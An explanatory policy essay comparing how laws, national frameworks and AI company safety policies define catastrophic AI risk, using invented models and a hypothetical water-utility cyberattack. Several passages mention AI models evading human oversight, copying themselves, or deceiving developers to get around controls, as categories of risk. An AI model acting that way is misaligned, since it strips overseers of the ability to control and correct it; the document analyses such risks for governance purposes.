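# Defining Extreme AI Risk: Where Governments and Companies Draw the Line, and Whether Rivals Can Agree on It

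## What does a definition of extreme AI risk have to settle?

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system will cause, or help someone cause, a disaster involving many deaths, very large economic damage, or the loss of human control over the system. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have repeatedly promised to prevent such disasters, but they define them differently, and each definition determines which models a promise covers.

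Three kinds of danger recur in these promises. Catastrophic misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do very great damage, as when a criminal group uses one to break into the computers that run a power grid. Mass-casualty uplift is a narrower form of misuse, in which a model gives a person extra ability, or "uplift", to make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. For example, a model might guide someone with no laboratory training through the production of a dangerous virus. Loss of control does not require a malicious user. It could involve an AI system that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its operators tried to shut it down. Experts disagree about how complete or lasting the loss must be to count.

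The parties who would have to agree on a definition are different kinds of rivals. The United States and China compete as states. The European Union matters mostly as a regulator, because companies that offer models there must follow its AI Act. The companies compete with one another, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one of them adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, the rest come under pressure to match it. None of these parties has much reason to take another's word, so they would need an operational threshold, a line precise enough that two parties applying the same test would agree whether a model has crossed it.

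### The choices inside a definition

To forbid AI models that create an unacceptable risk of mass death, a government has to decide how bad the outcome must be, how the model must cause it, how likely it must be, what baseline to compare that risk with, which test to use, who judges the result, and what happens if a model crosses the line. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked to aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries for guidance on most of these questions.

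A definition has to specify how severe the harm must be, and where and over what period to count it. Some US state laws set severity as a number of deaths or a sum of money. For area, US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within fifty. AI services reach the whole world, so the area may have to be unlimited. A twelve-month period would suit the business year, as Koessler and colleagues note, but would miss a biological weapons project that took several years. A definition also has to settle whether each kind of danger gets its own limit or all of them share one. US rocket launches once had separate risk limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each of 30 in a million. When the industry moved to a single limit for all three, the figure became 100 in a million, about the sum of the old ones. An AI rule that allowed a fixed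 amount of risk for each of ten kinds of attack would permit roughly ten times as much risk as a rule that allowed the same amount for all ten combined.

To decide whether a model caused a harm, a definition could use the legal "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. Used alone, the test would include a huge number of remote contributions. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a rule could count only direct effects. This would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of a worker who loses a job to AI. Even for direct effects, the harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the target can defend itself, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a dangerous capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself.

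Older industries set numerical limits on the likelihood of accidents. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators who share this method still disagree on the number. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they tolerate ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. They differ partly because they have to make moral judgments about how much benefit justifies a death and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. AI regulators would have to make the same judgments with far less accident data.

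For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattack, it makes sense to ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The definition must also specify the baseline for measuring the increase. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves can hide a large change. If a rule lets each new model add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, measured against the models already on sale, ten releases can add a full percentage point without any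 company breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

The remaining questions are how to test a model, who judges the result and what happens if the model crosses the threshold, and in practice the answers depend on each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a consensus threshold for biology in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025): a model capable of "significantly enabling non-expert actors to create biological threats", compared with other resources. Whether a model meets that threshold depends on what "significantly" means and who interprets it. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance stops a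 company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it measured was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low measurements. That incentive presumably grows with the severity of the consequence, which can be a notice to the board of directors, extra testing, a regulator's veto or a ban on release.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most existing and proposed rules state the point at which a duty begins in one of three units.

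A compute threshold is a limit set at a certain number of computing operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the US government rescinded in January 2025, required reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out the figure before training starts and an inspector can verify it.

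*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a compute threshold is weak because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. US export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem. In the 1990s they defined the machines by their theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". One remedy is a threshold that moves with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition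 keeps up with progress but can still miss a specialised system that scores poorly on general tests and is dangerous in one field.

A capability threshold draws the line at something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, which gives that example, reports that companies use capability thresholds more than any other type. They track the danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and better algorithms do not make them less accurate. But developers generally cannot measure a capability until they have trained the model, and good tests of complex abilities are hard to build. Capability thresholds also tend to leave out likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, and much less how probable that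 was. This can make a threshold too strict where attackers have no access to the model or society has strong defences.

A risk threshold directly specifies a probability and a severity. For example, it might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. The same units work for every danger, so a regulator can be equally strict about hacking and biological risks, and the rule still makes sense when the technology changes. But the risk is hard to estimate. There have been few past incidents, so the figures rest on modelling and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what it would be.

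Koessler and colleagues propose using all three in sequence. The company or regulator uses compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Separately, it sets a limit on risk, traces how particular abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold that triggers safeguards in everyday decisions. This approach seems sensible within one company or country, but it is a problem between rivals because the easier a threshold is to check from outside, the weaker its connection to the danger.

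### How one changed choice moves the line

A hypothetical rule on extreme AI risk might read, "No company may release an AI model that gives a person without scientific training significantly more help than a web search would in making a weapon able to kill 1,000 people."

Three invented models differ in size and in how much they help with weapons. Alder is a large general-purpose model whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It helps beginners far more than a web search does, but no more than a competitor's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Birch is a small model for genetic sequences whose training took 10²⁴ operations. It would help an experienced virologist a great deal but a beginner not at all. Cedar is as large as Alder, but its developer removed the dangerous biology from its training data, and it gives no one useful help with weapons.

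| Wording of the rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Baseline changed from a web search to "AI models already available" | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "A person without scientific training" changed to "any person" | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Test of help replaced by "training took more than 10²⁶ operations" | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

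The same definition can give different answers depending on how a model is tested. If Alder's developer tests the version that refuses dangerous requests, it may report no significant help, while an inspector who tests the model with the refusals switched off finds plenty. Executive Order 14110 addressed this in its broad definition by including models regardless of the safeguards their developers had added. It also set a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Birch.

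California legislators moved a line in this way in 2024. In May, the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the training cost more than $100 million. The cost condition excluded nothing at the time, since training at that scale already cost more than that. But as algorithms improved and computing grew cheaper, the May wording would have covered more and more models and the final wording fewer. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

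### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The first international text on the subject came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, including the United States and China (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It cited intentional misuse and unintended "issues of control", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It gave no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic, no baseline and no test. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and the text did not oblige anyone to hold back a model.

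Six months later, the UK and South Korea co-chaired a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised to check how close its models came to those thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's page on the commitments.

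The sixteen companies made a firm promise to stop, but they did not agree on what "intolerable" meant. Each chose its own thresholds and tests, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or other factors. The signatories added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not assign anyone outside the company to do so.

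In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU described severe AI risk more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had. They recognised that a model could pose severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The wording does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons, or help to a state's own weapons programme. The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China took part in the Seoul discussions, according to the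 UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not listed as a signatory.

In February 2025, the month of the French summit, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) still found no common definition or scale for intolerable risk. The companies' frameworks did not supply one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve developers' frameworks against established risk management practice. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

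## How do laws and national frameworks define a catastrophe?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define an AI risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The EU, China and the US federal government have adopted no such threshold. EU law describes large-scale risk in general terms, China's main framework sorts risks into categories and grades, and the US federal government has acted against individual models.

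A hypothetical attack helps to compare these definitions. A criminal group uses a frontier model to break into a city water utility's computers. The model finds a flaw in the control software and writes the code to exploit it. The criminals choose the target, launch the attack and change how the plant treats its water. Thirty people die, another 15 are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $700 million.

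### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law would not cover Birch, the small genetic model in the earlier example, no matter how dangerous it was.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". The wording in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a plain-text copy of the law, breaks down into five elements, and a risk must have all of them:

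- The risk is foreseeable and material. The law attaches no probability to either word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a sensible developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision.
- The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model does not have to be the only cause.
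- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss exceed $1 billion. Deaths and injuries go into the same count, and property can be intangible.
- The harm arises from a single incident. Twenty separate attacks that each killed five people would not add up to a catastrophe, unless a court treated them as one incident.
- The incident follows one of three routes. The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

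The law excludes some risks even if they have all five elements. It exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which presumably includes lawful military operations. It also exempts harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, amendments added several of these exemptions to address opponents' concerns.

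The exclusion for public information sets a fairly stable baseline. A developer cannot escape the definition by showing that a competitor's model already gives the same help, because the exclusion counts only sources other than foundation models. This avoids most of the drift Ziosi and colleagues described, in which each new model adds a little risk over the previous one. Some drift is still possible because people can post a model's answers on an ordinary website.

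The water attack falls short of both severity thresholds. It killed or seriously injured 45 people, six fewer than the law requires, and its $700 million in losses is well under $1 billion. The law does not combine the two measures, so an attack that comes close to both thresholds still does not qualify. Part of the $700 million might not count either, because medical bills and lost wages are not clearly property damage.

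The attack also falls outside the law's cyberattack route, and would have even if it had killed 500 people. The criminals chose the target and launched the attack, so the model did not act without meaningful human oversight. A lawyer might argue that poisoning a water supply amounts to releasing a chemical weapon, a term the law does not define. Otherwise, California's definition of an AI catastrophe excludes attacks in which a criminal uses a model as a very good hacking assistant. This gap is surprising because the legislature's own findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a catastrophic risk.

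However, the definition concerns the risk a model poses, which can be greater than the harm from a particular attack. A model that contributed to 45 casualties at one utility might also have been able to attack a larger one without human direction. If the developer could have foreseen that, the model posed a catastrophic risk regardless of how many casualties the actual attack caused. The casualty count is therefore not enough to determine whether a company assessed its model properly.

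The definition has modest legal consequences. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which risks the framework must cover, but the company chooses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", and so decides when a model has become too dangerous. The state can fine the company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

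Short summaries of this definition can change its threshold. The Assembly committee's synopsis gives it as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out the injured. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 35 would meet the casualty figure in the law but not the one in the synopsis. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* uses "50+", which would include an incident with exactly 50 casualties, although the statute excludes it. Rivals negotiating from translated summaries could easily believe they had agreed on the same number when they had not.

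### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with its own definition of disaster. Governor Hochul signed it that December, then signed a bill in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's in every element, including the three routes and the exclusion of share prices. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that the state adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, cut its maximum fines by 90%, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

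Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. It argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The water attack does not count as a catastrophe under any of the three laws, because neither its toll nor the way the harm came about meets their definitions.

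The three states' matching thresholds make compliance easier, but they are weak evidence that 50 people and $1 billion are the right figures, because New York and Illinois adopted California's wording rather than choosing the numbers independently. California's legislators did not explain in the law's opening findings why they chose those numbers.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports on whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties. The audit would catch a company that ignored its own framework, but it would not show whether a second team of experts testing the same model would agree that it posed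 a catastrophic risk, and an operational threshold requires that agreement.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets the definition. The law doesn't require a similar review of "catastrophic risk", even though that definition is harder to verify.

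### Lower figures and stronger duties in earlier bills

Two earlier texts used the term "critical harm" and attached a much stronger duty to it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE text, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

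| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | First RAISE text (replaced) | SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage | At least $1 billion in damages | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Cyberattack by a person with a model's help | Included, if the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | No separate route | No separate route |
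| Main duty | No release at unreasonable risk | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Water attack | Critical harm | Not critical harm | Not a catastrophe |

The water attack meets only the threshold in SB 1047. The bill set a lower figure for damage and included attacks that a human carried out with "precise instructions" from a model. The exploit code in the example would presumably count as such instructions, and a city's water system fits the bill's description of critical infrastructure. The bill also covered a "series of cyberattacks", so the damage from several smaller attacks could have been added together to reach $500 million. That much damage was enough on its own, so a court would have had to decide whether 30 deaths amounted to "mass casualties" only if the attack had caused less.

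New York's legislators were at first more cautious about holding developers responsible for harm done by people using their models. Under the first RAISE text, such harm would count against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were a foreseeable and probable consequence of that conduct, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented those actions. Gluck notes that the amended act dropped these conditions. The developer now need only have made a "material" contribution, which is easier to show. But the new text still covers only harm that arises in a few narrow ways, so the easier standard matters mostly for weapons and for models that act on their own.

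The numbers in these texts are a poor guide to how strict they are. When the governor and legislators amended New York's act, they lowered its casualty figure from 100 to just over 50, so it covers smaller disasters. They also removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, so the act requires much less of the companies that might contribute to those disasters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the states, where more demanding bills failed and those closer to what companies already did became law.

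### Systemic risk in the European Union

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. "Systemic risk" is a narrower term with three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that depend on the model.

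None of these conditions includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, a copy of the act's explanatory notes, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. A model that helped corrupt an election without injuring anyone could pose a systemic risk under EU law, but it could not pose a catastrophic risk under California law unless it also destroyed a great deal of property or threatened lives.

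The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Apart from manipulation, the list resembles the routes in SB 53, but the Code's wording on cyberattacks is broader. It covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and makes no exception for attacks that a human directs.

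The water attack is therefore the kind of risk a signatory must assess. Whether this model's risk was systemic depends on whether the harm could spread beyond the poisoned city. Many utilities buy the same control software, so a model able to break into one utility could probably break into others, and a shared flaw like this is a good example of harm spreading at scale.

A company can still release a model after finding that it poses a systemic risk. Under the Code's first commitment, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must ensure that systemic risks from their models are "acceptable", but each company sets and justifies its own criteria. Two signatories could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about the water attack and both follow the Code. The EU's AI Office supervises the signatories and can challenge their reasoning, whereas the Seoul signatories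 had no such supervisor. A rival government would still have to trust the office's judgement, because it would have no fixed measure to apply itself.

CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law, which seems right. It is less clear that the EU is stricter about the worst outcomes, because its definition does not distinguish a risk to 50 people from a risk to 50 million. Companies have to make that distinction in their own assessments.

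### When companies must report an incident

The state laws and the EU rules also specify what a company must report after something goes wrong, as SB 1047 would have done. The thresholds for reporting are much lower than those for catastrophe because reports are meant to warn officials early. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly" (quoted in DLA Piper 2025). It also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

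Companies that have signed the Code must make a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's parameters), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The water attack would fall under the two-day rule, and the deaths would require a report even if the water supply had not been disrupted.

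The proper comparison for the EU's one-death threshold is California's reporting rule, rather than the casualty figure of 50 in California's definition of a catastrophe. The EU threshold defines a serious incident and doesn't mean that a single death counts as a catastrophe. CSIS comes close to confusing the two when it contrasts the states' casualty figures with an EU approach that includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, since that list closely resembles the EU's definition of a serious incident.

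California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. In all three states, developers must report even a single injury if it results from loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's parameters. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of these four rules, only the last applies before anyone has been harmed.

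The criminals in the example were ordinary users. They did not steal the model, and it did not escape anyone's control or deceive its developer. In California, New York or Illinois, the developer would therefore have to report the attack only if it counted as a catastrophic risk that had come about, while a signatory of the EU Code would have to report it within two days. For this attack, the state rules and the EU Code differ more than their deadlines alone suggest.

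Legislators also dropped some early-warning requirements. The first RAISE text required a report within 72 hours of the theft or escape of a model's parameters, or of a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of greater danger, even if nobody was hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that California narrowed its draft in the same way, requiring reports of some types of incident only when they caused actual harm. Officials will now learn less about near misses, the most useful events for estimating how likely a disaster is.

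### Safety and security in China's framework

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. English speakers would probably call a malfunctioning model a safety problem and a stolen one a security problem, and put threats to a government in a third category, but *anquan* can refer to all three. China's main document on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, has "safety" in its official English title, but the bodies that produced it specialise in cybersecurity. China's national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released the text in September 2025.

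The framework is guidance, with no penalties of its own. It divides risks into those from the technology itself (such as flawed algorithms and poisoned training data), those from its use (such as cyberattacks and harmful content), and wider effects on society (such as disruption to employment). It also considers the possibility of AI escaping human control.

The passage on weapons covers nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters worried that, because models learn from very broad material and can look up more, extremists and terrorists might use them to gain knowledge and abilities that existing controls now keep out of their reach. The weapons route in California's SB 53 addresses a similar danger, but it lists radiological weapons instead of missiles. China's drafters also did not require the help to be "expert-level", and they gave no number of casualties.

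Under the framework, a risk's grade depends on where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. A capable system in a power grid would rank above a simple one in a video game. Lawmakers in the US states instead began with the size of the disaster. Converting between the two approaches requires assumptions about how much harm a system of a given grade might do.

Under this framework the water attack is clearly a harmful use of AI, and the target's importance to public life would raise its grade. The framework has no 50-casualty threshold that would exclude the attack. China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents sort them into four grades by factors such as disruption and economic loss, and an attack that did $700 million of damage to a city's water supply would presumably rank near the top. Like the EU's deadlines, those grades govern how officials respond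 to an incident, not how much risk a model may pose before its release.

China's binding rules give political content more prominence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require companies offering such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent their models from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. To the officials who enforce these rules, *anquan* ("safety" or "security") includes political stability as well as protection from terrorism. An American negotiator who agreed to cooperate on "AI safety" in general might find that the Chinese text included censorship. Agreeing to cooperate on a specific danger, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, would avoid most of this problem.

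China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and doing more to monitor and assess risks. It sets no threshold for a catastrophe, so the framework is still the fuller statement of what Chinese officials consider dangerous.

### US federal decisions on individual models

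The US federal government began 2026 opposed to new rules on AI development. A December 2025 executive order had created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. CSIS traces a shift in the government's attitude to April, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process to ensure that models were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

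The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The administration has not published the framework's tests.

The government also used compulsory powers. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In practice, this is close to a licensing system. Although the framework is voluntary, a company that expects the government to block any model the government objects to has good reason to seek approval first.

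These decisions applied to particular models and did not give other developers a severity figure or a list of dangerous capabilities to measure their own models against. The directive also distinguished between users by citizenship. This makes more sense as a way to keep a powerful tool from rival states than as a way to limit a catastrophe, since an American criminal could attack a water utility as easily as a foreign one. A Chinese official could reasonably see the restriction as an attempt to preserve an American advantage, and would have no published test to check whether safety was the main reason.

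It is therefore hard to predict how federal officials would handle the water attack. A model that can break into a utility's control system has the kind of ability that alarmed the administration in Mythos, so officials might restrict it before any attack, without having to show that 50 people were at risk. Or they might allow its release after private talks with the developer. Case-by-case decisions let the government respond within days to a danger that no legislator foresaw, which none of the state laws can do. But until officials publish the reasons for their decisions, developers cannot tell in advance which models the government will restrict, and other countries cannot promise to restrict the same kind.

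## Where do AI companies draw their own lines?

The state laws and the EU Code leave companies to decide when their own models have become too dangerous. Companies publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. OpenAI's main framework covers disasters with at least 40 times as many casualties as the minimum under California's law. Anthropic's gives no figure. The frameworks overlap most on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ more on what a company must do once a model becomes dangerous, and both OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to do less if a competitor is careless.

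The table below compares five of the largest developers outside China. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They describe the versions of the companies' policies that METR examined in December 2025. A "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

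| Framework | Version | Dangers covered | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Delay development, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
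| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, reviewed December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Halt deployment or development |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Reviewed December 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stop development |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Reviewed December 2025 | Malicious use (including weapons and cyberattacks), loss of control | Halt deployment |

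### How large a disaster counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. The real dollar gap is somewhat smaller, because economic damage includes losses, such as lost business, that may not count as property damage.

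The two definitions also set different ratios of financial loss to casualties. California's threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, a ratio of $20 million per person. OpenAI's minimum figures imply $100 million per person. OpenAI's thresholds are higher than California's for both kinds of harm, but the gap is much larger for financial loss.

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The attack on the water utility falls far below both figures.

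OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The second framework covers risks including a material contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. This paraphrase of California's law leaves out serious injuries, the same slip the California Assembly committee made in its synopsis. The omission may have no legal effect, since the law binds OpenAI whatever its framework says, and OpenAI offers the figure as one example of severe harm.

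The capability thresholds barely changed when OpenAI lowered the casualty figure. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers in the newer document repeat the older document's "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are very close. Koessler and colleagues recommended setting a limit on risk first and then working back to the capability that would exceed it. If OpenAI had done this, a 40-fold cut in the casualty figure should have lowered at least one threshold. OpenAI seems to have written its descriptions of dangerous capabilities more or less independently of the number of deaths.

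Anthropic deliberately avoids defining extreme risk with numbers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. It comes closest to a figure in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, a pandemic that killed millions. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" and Meta to "a catastrophic outcome". A rival could not tell from these phrases whether the companies mean disasters of the same size.

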